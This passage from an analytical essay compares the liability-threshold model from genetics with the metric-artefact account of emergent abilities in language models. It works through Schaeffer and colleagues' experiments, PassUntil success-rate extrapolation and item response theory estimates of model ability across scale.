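This is the earlier compute curve with its noise split into two parts. That curve used a single σ for all the variation between outcomes. For a benchmark, this variation is √(σ² + s²), and the average difficulty μ corresponds to the threshold T. Wu and colleagues derive the same algebra for human test-takers, with the second variance representing fluctuations in a person's own ability.

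The wider the spread of difficulty, the more ability has to grow to take the score from 10% to 90%.

| Spread of difficulty, s | Ability needed with noisy answers (σ = 1) | Ability needed without noise (σ = 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.6 units | 0 |
| 1 | 3.6 units | 2.6 units |
| 3 | 8.1 units | 7.7 units |

A benchmark score rises most steeply when the questions are equally hard, and the rise is a vertical step if the answers are also free of noise. When the spread in difficulty, s, is large, removing the noise hardly matters. Greedy decoding can therefore flip a single question from wrong to right without making the benchmark score jump, because the questions flip one after another as ability rises.

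Arithmetic may have become the standard example of an abrupt jump partly because three-digit additions are probably much closer to each other in difficulty than MMLU's questions, which cover 57 subjects. The apparent jumps on MMLU may only reflect the wide gaps between model sizes.

The normal curve of difficulty is only a convenient assumption, since a benchmark's designers can choose any mixture of questions. If half the questions are easy and half are very hard, the score rises as ability increases, levels off near 50% and then rises again. *Item Response Scaling Laws* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2026) avoids the assumption by giving each question its own logistic curve and averaging the curves. In its model, ability rises linearly with the logarithm of compute.

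Researchers can measure σ and s separately in a language model because it can answer the same question afresh any number of times. This is hard to do with people, who cannot completely forget their previous thoughts, as Wang (2025) notes in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*. Wang splits the total variance of a score into *prediction noise*, which comes from different answers to the same question, and *data noise*, which comes from the choice of questions.

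The repeated answers that Zhang and colleagues collected give a rough idea of whether σ or s is larger. If the two were equal and the model's ability matched the average difficulty, success rates on individual questions would be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A larger s would push them towards the two ends. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the rates clustered more at the ends, though partly because most of its questions were easy for the models. On MMLU-Pro, IFEval and MuSR, the rates were spread across the whole range, so the noise in single answers on those tests is probably not small compared with the differences in difficulty.

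They also found that Llama 3.1 70B, the largest of their four models, gave the most consistent results, and suggested that larger models may reason more stably. If noise does shrink as models grow, Falconer's assumption of equal spread fails and scores rise more steeply than the formula predicts. But a more able model would have more success rates close to 1 even if its noise stayed the same, so the consistent results don't show whether noise shrinks.

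### A hidden score above a cutoff

A recent account of emergence uses the same structure as its definition of a yes-or-no ability. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, a monograph on the theory of deep learning, lets Z be a continuous score for a model at scale s, and τ a cutoff that depends on the task. The ability that a pass-or-fail benchmark reports is then

A = P(Z > τ).

This has the same form as Falconer's P(L > T). Zhao adds that A can change sharply even if the distribution of Z changes smoothly with scale. In Zhao's example, the score rises with the logarithm of scale and has no noise (the threshold curve with σ = 0), so the reported ability jumps from 0 to 1 when the score passes the cutoff.

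The definition does not specify what makes Z vary. It could be the random draw in sampling, the choice of question or the seed, and each would give a different curve for the same model. Zhao uses the example to show how a metric can create a jump, and separately defines "mechanistic emergence" for cases where a qualitatively different mechanism forms inside the network. But the formula would also fit a cutoff in the model's own behaviour, such as the one in greedy decoding.

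### What corresponds to genes?

The obvious candidate is the model's weights, the learned parameters that every copy of a model shares. This works well for repeated answers to one question, because the weights and the question stay the same while the random draw varies. Similarly, Wright's inbred guinea pigs shared nearly all their genes but still differed in how many toes they had.

The analogy between a model's weights and an animal's genes fails for training runs that differ only in seed. These runs share an architecture, training data and training procedure but end with different weights, so the weights resemble the grown animal more than its genes.

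The questions in a benchmark fit the analogy least well. Falconer's model compares many individuals against one threshold, whereas a benchmark tests a single language model on many questions, each with its own threshold. The language model's ability is constant, so all the variation comes from the questions and from noise. Heritability therefore has a counterpart, λ², only if the population includes many language models of different abilities.

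Language models have no equivalent of a family study. *Thinking positively* applies the liability-threshold model to high intelligence in twins and estimates the heritability of the liability at 0.42. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins share about half of the genes that vary between people, so comparing the two kinds separates genetic influences from environmental ones. Two language models from the same company may share data and design, but no law of inheritance fixes how much they have in common. However, researchers can retrain a model with one ingredient changed and everything else the same, an experiment that human geneticists cannot run on people.

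A normal curve is also harder to justify for a language model. Fisher could justify it because many small genetic contributions add up, but the causes of a model's ability need not be small, independent or additive. A single mechanism that many answers depend on could act more like a major gene.

The scale is arbitrary in both fields. *Heritability of Working in a Creative Profession* notes that liability is a theoretical construct whose scale researchers have to define, usually with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that ability also has no natural zero or unit, and cautions that an ability estimate does not automatically carry over from one group of test-takers to another. We therefore can't interpret an ability of 1.5 without knowing which models and questions set the scale.

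### Does a model have a stable propensity?

AI researchers often talk about a model's *propensity* to do something, such as answer safely or deceive, as if it were a fixed property like a person's blood type. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* comes close to this when it estimates a single hidden trait from a language model's safe and unsafe responses. The paper checks its estimates by fitting the statistical model separately to two halves of its set of language models. This tests whether the prompts' estimated difficulties depend on which language models were included, but not whether rewording the prompts would change a language model's estimated trait.

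Qu and colleagues cite evidence that slight typos, synonyms or a different prompt order can substantially change a model's outputs. Wang counts prompt formatting as another source of noise, and Zhao treats the way a researcher prompts a model as part of the ability being measured.

The threshold model can account for the effects of prompt wording in two ways. If a new wording makes a task harder by the same amount for every model, it raises the threshold. If wordings vary at random, their effects add a third variance to σ² + s², which makes the benchmark curve more gradual. But if one wording helps one model and another wording helps a different model, no single number can describe either model's propensity. Testing the same models on several versions of each prompt would show which case is closest to the truth, because only the last would change the models' ranking by more than chance allows.

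Falconer's liability included a person's circumstances as well as their susceptibility. A prompt is a circumstance in this sense, so the threshold model allows a language model's liability to depend on the prompt. A measured propensity therefore applies to a language model on a particular set of prompts, and the same language model could be far below the threshold on one set and above it on another.

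## Where does the metric-artefact account differ?

Falconer's model places the threshold in the thing being studied, such as an infant's stomach, whereas the *metric-artefact account* places it in the scoring. On this view, abrupt jumps come from scoring smoothly improving outputs with a nonlinear or discontinuous metric. Aarohi Srivastava and colleagues discussed in 2022 whether scoring might partly explain the jumps. In 2023, Schaeffer and colleagues turned that idea into precise predictions and tested them.

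The metric-artefact account concerns answers that a model has already given. Researchers can mark the same answers in two ways, and an ability that seems to appear abruptly under one marking scheme may improve gradually under the other. The paper behind this account supports it with a short formula and several experiments. The formula is itself a threshold model, so the two accounts are closer than they appear in the debate.

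### How small errors multiply

Suppose that a model's loss on a task falls as a power law in its number of parameters, N:

loss = (N/c)^α,

where c is a constant and α is negative. Because the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct token (a piece of text), the probability of getting one token right is exp(−(N/c)^α). If an answer has L tokens and exact match requires all of them, and if errors at different tokens are independent, the probabilities multiply:

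accuracy = [exp(−(N/c)^α)]^L.

For a five-token answer, this gives the following figures.

| Success per token | Chance that all five are right | Average number of wrong tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 33% | 1 |
| 0.95 | 77% | 0.25 |

Success per token and accuracy both rise by 30 points between the first row and the second. Between the second and the third, success per token rises by only 15 points, but accuracy rises by about 45. The last column corresponds to *token edit distance*, the metric that Schaeffer and colleagues recommend for comparison. It is the number of tokens that must be added, deleted or replaced to correct the model's answer, and is roughly L times the error rate per token.

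They name two further causes of apparent jumps: too few test questions and too few large models.

The independence assumption is false, as the paper acknowledges in a footnote. Its appendix also replaces the average of a logarithm with the logarithm of an average, which it admits is a crude approximation. How much these problems matter depends on how far real results depart from the formula. *Rationally Linearized MLPs* (2026) describes a case where the formula works fairly well. Replacing some of a model's layers with approximations added a small error at each token, and the loss in accuracy grew from 3% on answers of about 1,500 tokens to 41% on answers of about 16,000. A constant error rate of 2 to 4 per 100,000 tokens roughly accounts for both figures.

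But Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) argue in *Beyond Exponential Decay* that errors in long outputs depend on a handful of decision points rather than on every token equally. If a 500-token solution contains only ten tokens where the model could plausibly go wrong, L should be closer to 10 than to 500. Accuracy then falls more slowly with length than the formula predicts, and it stops falling if longer answers add no decision points.

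### What the experiments found

Schaeffer and colleagues first tested four GPT-3 models in OpenAI's public API, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. They showed the models two worked examples, then had them multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers. When the answer had four or five digits, exact-match accuracy jumped abruptly with model size, while token edit distance for the same outputs improved gradually. As answers got longer, accuracy fell roughly geometrically and edit distance worsened roughly linearly, as the formula predicts.

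The geometric decline is the most persuasive of these results, because the formula predicted a specific pattern that the data could have contradicted. The smoothness of the curves is harder to judge from four models, the largest of which is 26 times the size of the next. Berti and colleagues point out that some of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular and that the paper reports no statistical test of how well the formula fits. They also object to the logarithmic vertical axis on the chart of results from a larger set of questions, because it gives a rise from 10% to 100% the same space as a rise from 0.01% to 0.1%. The chart does show that small models can sometimes succeed, but accuracy on the longer answers still rises from below 10% to nearly 100% as the models grow.

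Schaeffer and colleagues next looked for jumps across BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for language models. If jumps were a property of models and tasks, they should appear under every reasonable metric, but the team found possible jumps under at most 5 of the benchmark's 39 preferred metrics. They also checked a list of emergent abilities that Jason Wei had compiled by hand. Over 92% of the BIG-Bench cases on that list were measured with one of two metrics, exact match or *multiple choice grade*, which gives a model 1 if the correct option has the highest probability and 0 otherwise.

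Those percentages are hard to interpret without knowing what share of all BIG-Bench results used these two metrics. If the share was nine tenths, nine tenths of the jumps would appear under them even if the metric made no difference. The count of 39 also includes measures such as gender bias and fairness, where nobody would look for an emerging ability. The survey fits the metric-artefact account, but it is weaker evidence than scoring the same outputs with two different metrics.

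To find possible jumps automatically, the survey used an *emergence score* taken from earlier work on BIG-Bench. Apart from a plus or minus sign for direction, it is

(highest result − lowest result) / √(median of the squared steps between successive models).

Berti and colleagues object that the survey counted only scores above 100 as emergent. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, most people would call the last step a jump. But their emergence score is only 8.5, which is the range of 85 points divided by the median step of 10.

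Converting those four results to liability supports the objection. On Falconer's normal scale, the steps are 0.36, 0.44 and 2.12 standard deviations. The final step is still about five times as large as the others, so a steady rise in liability does not explain it if each model is larger than the one before by the same factor. However, the emergence score ignores the spacing between models, and a large gap before the last one could account for the whole difference. Schaeffer and colleagues anticipated part of this problem. They said the score only suggests emergence, so they also used Wei's list.

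They then rescored the published BIG-Bench outputs of Google's LaMDA models. On tasks where LaMDA jumped under multiple choice grade, the jumps disappeared when they switched to the *Brier score*. With two options, this is the squared difference between 1 and the probability the model gave to the correct option. If that probability rises from 49% to 51%, the multiple choice grade goes from 0 to 1, while the Brier score improves only from 0.26 to 0.24. The demonstration is clean but covered only three tasks, and Berti and colleagues note that one of them, on Swahili proverbs, had not shown a jump under the original metric either.

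Finally, Schaeffer and colleagues deliberately created jumps in image-processing networks, which they chose because they knew of no reports of abrupt jumps there. One family of networks compressed and reconstructed small photographs, with an error that fell smoothly as the networks grew. When the researchers defined a new metric, the share of images whose reconstruction error was below a chosen cutoff, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. Other networks classified handwritten characters or digits. Their accuracy rose gradually on single images but abruptly when they had to classify several in a row correctly to earn any credit.

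The photograph experiment has the same structure as Falconer's model. Each test image has a continuous reconstruction error, a cutoff divides the images into successes and failures, and the incidence of success climbs steeply as the average error falls. We know where this threshold came from because the researchers chose it. The experiment shows that a metric can produce a jump on its own, but it can't show that the jumps other people had reported arose in the same way.

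The paper also raises the possibility that some reported jumps are flukes. With about 220 tasks, 40 metrics and 10 model families, there are roughly 88,000 combinations (the paper gives about a million, which seems to be a slip), so chance could produce some isolated cases. Chance is a poor explanation for arithmetic, where GPT-3 and LaMDA independently showed the same pattern.

### The formula as a threshold model

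Schaeffer and colleagues do not describe their formula as a threshold model, but a little algebra turns it into one. Write |α| for the size of the exponent without its minus sign. Give every token a random difficulty drawn from the standard Gumbel distribution, the skewed curve that also describes how a language model samples its words. The chance that a Gumbel variable falls below x is exp(−e^(−x)). If the model gets a token right whenever |α|·ln(N/c) exceeds the token's difficulty, then

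P(token right) = exp(−e^(−|α|·ln(N/c))) = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which is the paper's formula for one token.

To get the whole answer right, the model must beat the hardest of the L tokens. The largest of L independent Gumbel variables has the same distribution as a single one, G, shifted upwards by ln L. The answer is therefore right when

|α|·ln(N/c) − G > ln L.

The left side is the liability, which rises with the logarithm of model size and varies because of the Gumbel noise G. The threshold is ln L. As a check, a success rate of 0.8 per token corresponds to |α|·ln(N/c) = 1.50, and the threshold for five tokens is ln 5 = 1.61. The chance that G is below 1.50 − 1.61 = −0.11 is 33%, which matches the table.

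This form separates the position of the rise from its steepness. Lengthening the answer raises the threshold, which moves the curve towards larger models but does not make it steeper on a logarithmic axis. An answer of L tokens needs L^(1/|α|) times as many parameters as a one-token answer to reach the same accuracy. With |α| = 1.3, a five-token answer needs 3.4 times as many and a fifty-token answer needs 20 times as many.

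Alpay and Alakkad (2026), in *Finite Certificates for In-Context Determinacy and a Threshold Theory of Emergence*, derive the same factor for answers with several fields that must all be correct. They also say that requiring more fields sharpens the apparent jump, which is true if the horizontal axis shows the success rate for a single field, p, because p⁵ climbs faster than p near 1. But as p approaches 100%, each further point of success requires a larger increase in model size. Under the power law, the two effects cancel exactly on a logarithmic axis of model size.

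Longer answers nevertheless look more abrupt on the published charts. Miranda, who co-wrote the paper with Schaeffer and others, said in an interview that the formula already produces sharp jumps for a single token and that longer answers make them worse. The algebra supports the first claim, but the extra sharpness for longer answers probably comes from which models the charts include. If the smallest model already gets most single tokens right, the chart shows only the flat top of the one-token curve but shows the five-token curve from the start of its climb. Guessing adds to the contrast, because a random digit is right one time in ten and five random digits are all right only one time in 100,000.

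The same reasoning applies to changing the metric. Token edit distance follows the one-token curve, turned upside down and multiplied by L. Under the paper's formula, replacing exact match with edit distance therefore moves the rise in performance to smaller models without making it more gradual. If the tested models are all past that rise, the result looks smooth.

This exact cancellation depends on the power law. If success per token followed a logistic curve in log N, longer answers would steepen the rise somewhat, but they would shift its position far more. The climb from 10% to 90% success would shrink from 4.4 units of liability for a one-token answer to 3.3 for a five-token answer, and it would stay above 3.08 at any length.

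Under the power law, the steepness depends on |α|, which measures how fast the loss on the task falls as N grows. Accuracy of 10% corresponds to −0.83 on the Gumbel scale and 90% to 2.25, a distance of 3.08. A tenfold increase in N raises average liability by 2.30·|α|, so fitting the climb from 10% to 90% into one tenfold increase requires |α| = 1.34, which means the loss must fall to about a twentieth of its previous value. If the loss only halves with each tenfold increase, |α| is 0.3 and the same climb takes 29,000 times as many parameters. Multiplying errors over a long answer cannot turn such slow progress into an abrupt jump.

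Loss on ordinary text falls much more slowly than an exponent of 1.34 would require. Under this formula, arithmetic performance can jump abruptly only if loss on the digits of a sum falls much faster than loss on text in general. The scoring rule then determines the model size at which users and researchers notice the improvement, but something about the task or training has to make the underlying improvement fast.

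GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition give a rough estimate of the exponent. For accuracy to rise from 8% at 13 billion parameters to 80% at 175 billion, |α| must be about 0.93, which means the loss falls by 88% with each tenfold increase in size. Extending this curve down to the version with 6.7 billion parameters, which Berti and colleagues round to 6 billion, predicts an accuracy of 0.9%, compared with the observed 1%. A normal curve through the same two points predicts 2.4%.

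That match is encouraging, though one point can't establish the shape of a curve. It suggests that the lower part of GPT-3's climb, which looked too steep for Falconer's normal curve, may be expected when several tokens must all be right. A Gumbel curve rises from zero more abruptly than it approaches 100%. When accuracy goes from 0.01% to 50%, about half of the gain in liability comes before accuracy reaches 10%, compared with two thirds on the normal curve. A long flat stretch therefore contains less hidden progress than Falconer's table would suggest.

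### Where the cutoff lies

The two accounts differ on where the threshold comes from and whether it matters beyond how the test is scored. If the formula is a threshold model, its arithmetic is the same under both.

In Communications of the ACM's *Is It Possible to Truly Understand Performance in LLMs?*, Schaeffer imagines 100 basketball players who each take 100 shots. If one player makes 90 and the others fall just short, a rule that counts only players who reach 90% gives the group a success rate of 1%, although the players make about 88% of their shots on average. The 90% rule is arbitrary, and a coach who used it would learn little about the team.

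Boaz Barak draws a different conclusion from the same mathematics. In *Emergent abilities and grokking*, on the blog Windows on Theory, he describes an athlete learning to jump over a one-metre hurdle. The height of the jump rises gradually with training, while the chance of clearing the hurdle rises sharply. Measuring the height would reveal the gradual progress, but the athlete would still have to clear the hurdle. Barak argues that many real tasks are like this, especially long chains of reasoning in which one wrong step can derail everything after it.

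So an abrupt jump that disappears under a continuous metric is evidence for both accounts. The paper's central experiment, which marks the same outputs twice, shows that something smooth underlies the jump, and both accounts assume this. Falconer would also have expected liability, if it could be measured directly, to vary smoothly between healthy and affected infants, even though the affected infants would still have had blocked stomachs.

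| Situation | Metric-artefact account | Liability-threshold account |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers re-mark the same answers with partial credit | The jump disappears, and nothing remains to be explained | The new score may rise smoothly, but completely right answers still go from rare to common |
| Nobody marks the answers | There is no jump | A jump remains if the system or the task imposes the cutoff |
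| Answers get longer | Accuracy falls geometrically | The threshold rises by ln L, which gives the same figures if the noise is Gumbel |
| The test has many more questions | Small models score above zero | The same |
| An answer has one wrong digit | It deserves most of the credit | It may be worth nothing |
| A continuous metric jumps as well | The account fails for that case | The account fails too, unless the liability itself jumped |

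The third and fourth rows do not distinguish between the two accounts, and the last row is a problem for both. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) reports jumps of the kind described in the last row, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that the choice of metric explains some published cases but not all.

Only the remaining rows distinguish the accounts, and they depend on the task. For multiple-choice questions, the distinction can depend on how the model chooses its answers. If it samples them, the cutoff in the multiple choice grade metric exists only in the scoring. Under greedy decoding, the model's answer changes at the same point as the grade, so the grade reflects the model's behaviour.

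Alpay and Alakkad suggest a way to tell the two kinds of cutoff apart. They gave a panel of language models problems whose answers had several fields and could be checked automatically. Exact-match scores stayed near zero until a single system passed the threshold, while a graded score rose smoothly. Because only one system passed, the results are weak evidence about the shape of the jump. Their feedback procedure is more interesting. The checker tells a model how its answer is wrong, without giving the right one, and the model tries again. They prove that, if the model can act on such feedback, the procedure removes a threshold created by the metric but leaves a real gap in arithmetic ability intact.

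This works only for tasks with an automatic checker. It also changes the question slightly, from whether a model can produce a right answer on the first attempt to whether it can reach one with help. The second question may be more relevant for software that can test its own output and retry, but it isn't for a message that can be sent only once.

Havlík (2025) argues in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* that the dispute over metrics misses what makes neural networks emergent. In his view, they are emergent because their abilities come from the interaction of many simple parts. This is the older meaning of "emergent", from the study of complex systems, and it doesn't help explain why some curves are steep.

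### How much Schaeffer and colleagues claim

The published paper makes a narrower claim than its title suggests. Schaeffer and colleagues conclude only that some previously reported emergent abilities appear to be mirages, and they do not deny that large language models can have such abilities. They also allow for a rival explanation by Ethan Caballero and colleagues, in which the power law itself has a break, so that performance really does start to improve faster at some scale. In the threshold model, the liability curve would then bend at that scale. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the two explanations could hold for different abilities.

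Schaeffer and colleagues made the caption of their main diagram more cautious between versions. In the May 2023 preprint, they ended it by stating that the researcher's choice of metrics creates emergent abilities. In the published version, they ended it by stating that this choice can explain the observation and that no fundamental change in the models is required. The published claim follows from the experiments, but the earlier one would require ruling out other causes.

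Schaeffer went further in public. In Stanford HAI's *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), he says that the mirage exists only because of the choice of metric, and that if artificial general intelligence emerges, "we should be able to see it coming". To see it coming, a forecaster would need a smooth metric and would also have to know which metric tracks the dangerous ability and what value of it counts as enough. By September 2024, in Imbue's *Rylan Schaeffer, Stanford* (2024), he said it was still undecided whether emergent abilities exist. He described the paper's main lesson as the need to consider together how a model improves, how researchers score it and how much test data they have.

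In Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?*, Tianshi Li of Northeastern University says the paper does not explain which metrics will show an abrupt improvement, or when. She is only partly right about the metrics, because the paper predicts jumps under those that are discontinuous or that multiply errors, and predicts how accuracy should fall with length. It is much less help in predicting when jumps will occur, since the constants c and α must come from measurements of the particular task.

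### Is exact match the right target?

Jason Wei, who led the 2022 paper on emergent abilities, gave the most direct reply to the metric-artefact account. In *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*, he accepts that some jumps become smooth under another metric but denies that this makes them unimportant. Someone who asks a chatbot for 15 + 23 wants 38. An answer of 37 may be closer than −2.591, but giving it partial credit does not help test whether the model can add, and any rule for how much to give would be arbitrary. He adds that researchers build models to do well on benchmarks, so a benchmark should measure what people want.

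The choice of metric is arbitrary. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. A model that answers 2724 has only one wrong digit, so it does well on edit distance, although it is off by 7,000. Conversely, a model that answers 9,999 when the right answer is 10,000 is off by only 1 but has no digit right. Edit distance and numerical error would therefore rank these two mistakes in opposite orders. Both metrics are continuous enough to smooth out a jump, and neither is obviously the true measure of skill at addition.

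Schaeffer's co-authors reply that people do not judge each other so harshly. In the interview about their work, Miranda observes that a student who forgets to carry a one still gets some credit, because nobody concludes from one slip that the student can't do mathematics. Koyejo similarly warns in Communications of the ACM that benchmarks without partial credit can mislead. The same article contrasts tasks that may suit all-or-nothing marking, such as adding 1 + 1 or translating a single word, with an otherwise excellent summary that contains one factual error.

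The two sides are partly answering different questions. Partial credit is a sensible way to estimate liability, while exact match records whether the outcome occurred. A teacher gives partial credit to a student who forgets a carry because the written working shows that the student understands the method, which is what the exam tests. A shopkeeper who gets the wrong total from the same student has no use for the working. Edit distance is a rather poor substitute for the teacher's partial credit, since it counts matching digits without measuring how the model arrived at them.

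On the forum LessWrong, readers of Schaeffer and colleagues argued about whether accuracy or edit distance is the more natural metric. One commenter objected that people had chosen accuracy before anyone knew how it would behave with scale, whereas Schaeffer and colleagues picked edit distance afterwards to remove a known jump. With enough freedom to choose a metric, one can straighten almost any curve in hindsight. Another commenter replied that partial credit is an ordinary idea that somebody could easily have had in advance, and that if the new metrics are not merely curve-fitting, they should keep showing smooth progress on later benchmarks. The first commenter asked what the new metrics had successfully predicted so far.

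The objection that a metric was chosen in hindsight is partly fair for edit distance. It is weaker for the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950 and which statisticians use because a forecaster can't improve it by misstating a probability. It is weaker still for log-likelihood, which language models are trained to improve. Exact match also isn't always the natural choice. It would fail many excellent essays and translations because they don't reproduce a reference text word for word.

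For some abilities, partial success has almost no practical effect. Another forum commenter gave the example of designing a pathogen, where a design that is 90% complete might be harmless and a complete one catastrophic. A safety researcher would want to track the continuous quantity for warning, but the danger would still arrive at a threshold. That threshold would not be an artefact of the metric, even if a continuous score made progress towards it look smooth.

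Schaeffer and colleagues come close to this point in their limitations section, where they say that the best metric arguably depends on human preferences and that they know of no study measuring whether human judgement has thresholds. If people find a translation useless until it reaches a certain quality and then rely on it completely, smooth improvement in the model would abruptly change how they use it. Scoring the translations differently would not remove this cutoff, because it would come from the users.

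## Does the underlying quantity rise smoothly when measured?

Both the threshold model and the metric-artefact account assume that a smoothly changing quantity underlies an abrupt jump. Researchers can check this by estimating the liability of a series of models and plotting it against scale.

For a task that takes many steps, researchers usually have to infer the liability. Some measure very small success rates and convert them into a liability, while others estimate a model's ability from its answers to many questions.

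### Success rates too small for an ordinary test

Hu and colleagues' method, *PassUntil*, counts how many attempts a model needs to solve a question. For it, they trained two series of models, one on computer code and the other on a mixture of code and text, in seven sizes from 0.03 billion to 2.4 billion parameters. All the models had similar proportions and about 20 training tokens per parameter, so little besides scale changed from one size to the next.

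Like Schaeffer and colleagues, they started from a power law for the loss and derived a success rate of P = exp(−c·N^(−α)), where N is the number of parameters. Taking logarithms twice gives

−log(−log P) = α·log N − log c.

In the Gumbel form of the threshold model, the left side of the formula is how far the average liability is above the threshold. So if the formula is right, average liability plotted against the logarithm of model size is a straight line.

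The line was very nearly straight on three tests. HumanEval consists of 164 programming problems, Date Understanding tests calendar reasoning, and Emoji Movie, a standard example of an abrupt jump, requires a model to name a film from a row of emojis. Hu and colleagues fitted the line to the six smaller models and used it to predict the largest model's success rate, both for each test's average and question by question.

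| Test and model series | Actual success rate | Predicted from the average | Predicted question by question |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval, code | 5.990% | 6.550% | 5.987% |
| HumanEval, code and text | 4.279% | 5.191% | 4.402% |
| Date Understanding, code and text | 0.346% | 0.377% | 0.352% |
| Emoji Movie, code and text | 0.261% | 0.238% | 0.311% |

The first row contains the paper's best-known result, a prediction within 0.05% of the true value. It is the most accurate of the four predictions, and the question-by-question prediction for Emoji Movie was 19% too high. The extrapolation was also short, because the largest model was only 1.6 times the size of the next largest. Still, at such low success rates, an error of 19% is only 0.03 units of liability. In an ordinary run through the 41 Emoji Movie questions, even the largest model would have scored zero about nine times in ten.

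Hu and colleagues made some choices that helped the fit. They removed nine film titles that are common words, such as *It*, because models of every size produced them by chance about equally often. The smaller models never solved some of the harder problems, so for these the question-by-question method relied on the loss for the correct answer. Hu and colleagues checked how loss was related to success rate on easier problems and applied the same relationship to the harder ones. The prediction therefore combines measured success rates with loss, which researchers already knew to be smooth.

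Success rates on single questions rose less evenly than the averages. On one of the easier HumanEval problems, the rate went from 0.4% to 5% to 35% over the first three model sizes. It then stayed at 36% when the model doubled in size, before rising to 57% and 80%. At the problem's average rate of improvement, the doubling should have raised it to about 57%. The published rates are all multiples of 1/1,600, which suggests 1,600 attempts per model, enough to make sampling error far too small to explain the pause. With only one model of each size, it is hard to say whether the problem itself or an unlucky training run caused the pause.

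### Tasks that sped up

Hu and colleagues also tested models on eight tasks that require learning an odd rule from four examples. One task is to rewrite the date 2015-10-22 as !10!22!2015!. On five tasks, liability rose faster and faster as the models grew, so a straight line did not fit. They call this *accelerated emergence*. The smallest models never succeeded on the other three tasks, even in 100,000 attempts, which left too few points to judge the shape of the curve.

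These tasks are a problem for the simplest version of the threshold model, in which liability rises by the same amount with every tenfold increase in scale. Their curves bend upwards gradually and do not show a discontinuity. Hu and colleagues describe most of the curves as "a bit twisty". Each curve is based on only 20 questions and at most seven models.

The bend also depends on the link function. Suppose that liability rises in equal steps on Falconer's normal scale, taking the success rate from 0.13% to 2.3%, 16% and 50%. On the Gumbel scale, those success rates are 0.56, 0.72 and 0.98 units apart, so Hu and colleagues would classify the task as accelerating. Strong acceleration would bend upwards on both scales, but mild acceleration on one can be steady growth on the other. Since nobody knows the right link function for these tasks, "faster than the scaling law" is a safer description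 than "faster than a smooth liability allows".

One popular explanation for abrupt jumps is that a task requires several reasoning steps, all of which must succeed. Hu and colleagues proved that this cannot cause acceleration on their scale, assuming that each step follows the scaling law and that the success rates multiply. Under these assumptions, −log P for the whole task is the sum of the −log P values for the steps. At small model sizes, quick progress on the easy steps reduces this sum fast. Once the easy steps are nearly certain to succeed, the hardest step accounts for almost all the remaining failures, so performance on the whole task can only improve as fast as performance on that step. If all the steps improve at the same rate, growth is steady, as it was for the tokens of a long answer in the formula of Schaeffer and colleagues.

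They then looked for a mechanism that would bend the line upward instead. A *circuit* is a part of a neural network that performs a particular computation. Suppose a model contains two circuits that can each solve the task, and the model succeeds as often as the better one. A circuit that is poor in small models but improves quickly with size will eventually overtake one that starts better but improves slowly. From then on, the liability follows the steeper line.

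These invented figures illustrate both cases. In the first, the two steps start equally hard, but each tenfold increase in model size divides −log P by 10 for one and by 2 for the other. In the second, one circuit gains 0.5 units of liability for the same increase and the other gains 2.

| Model size | Two steps, both needed: success rate | Gain in liability | Two circuits, better one counts: success rate | Gain in liability |
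|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | | 7% | |
| 10 | 30% | 1.20 | 19% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 59% | 0.84 | 69% | 1.50 |

The proof about steps is sound on its assumptions. Needing several steps can keep a score near zero for longer, but it doesn't make liability grow faster. The evidence for the circuits is much weaker. Hu and colleagues fitted a blend of two straight lines to the accelerating tasks, and it followed the data better than one line did. A better fit is expected, because the blend has twice as many adjustable parameters. They did not look for the circuits inside their models, and they call their test of the idea "superficial".

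If the idea is right, it departs from Falconer's model, which adds up the causes of liability. A network that relies on its better circuit instead has a liability equal to the larger of two quantities. That liability is still continuous, but measurements taken while the slow circuit is the better one show almost no trace of the fast one.

### Ability across thousands of checkpoints

PassUntil works only on tasks where guessing fails, so it can't be used on multiple-choice tests. Truong and colleagues, who include Schaeffer and his co-author Sanmi Koyejo, analyzed those tests using item response theory. Their data came from an existing experiment in which researchers had trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 mixtures of text. Including copies saved during training, there were 6,612 checkpoints, each of which had answered 37,682 questions from ten benchmarks.

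Researchers recorded the probability that a checkpoint gave to the correct option instead of marking the answer right or wrong. The probability carries far more information. In simulations of the simplest item response model, probabilities from two models were enough to recover the questions' difficulties almost perfectly, while right-or-wrong marks were needed from at least 64 models.

Truong and colleagues estimated every question's difficulty and discrimination using checkpoints trained on five of the text mixtures. For checkpoints trained on the other 20, they estimated ability from only 50 questions per benchmark. Ability rose roughly linearly with the logarithm of training compute on all ten benchmarks. The estimation method doesn't force this result, because it gives each checkpoint its own ability score regardless of size.

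The evidence for the straight line is weaker than the number of checkpoints suggests. The fit uses only the final checkpoint of each model size, so a line has at most 14 points. The largest model also has only 1 billion parameters, while GPT-3's scores on three-digit addition rose sharply at around 13 billion. Ability could rise smoothly up to 1 billion parameters and still jump in larger models.

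In a more demanding test, Truong and colleagues split each benchmark by difficulty, estimated ability from the easy part alone, and predicted how scores on the hard part would rise with compute. The predictions closely matched the actual scores. Ability estimated from ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, also predicted scores on the harder ARC Challenge. Ability estimates from the two sets had a correlation of 0.99.

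Progress on easy questions predicted progress on hard ones, which should not have happened if the hard questions depended on a separate skill that appeared abruptly. This is good evidence for a shared liability. However, the method had already used other models of the same sizes to estimate each hard question's difficulty and its discrimination, meaning how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. If those models had suddenly started to get a question right, the method would have given that question a high discrimination. The test therefore shows that the timing of progress on hard questions follows general ability, but it could not have detected a jump that every family of models makes at the same level of ability.

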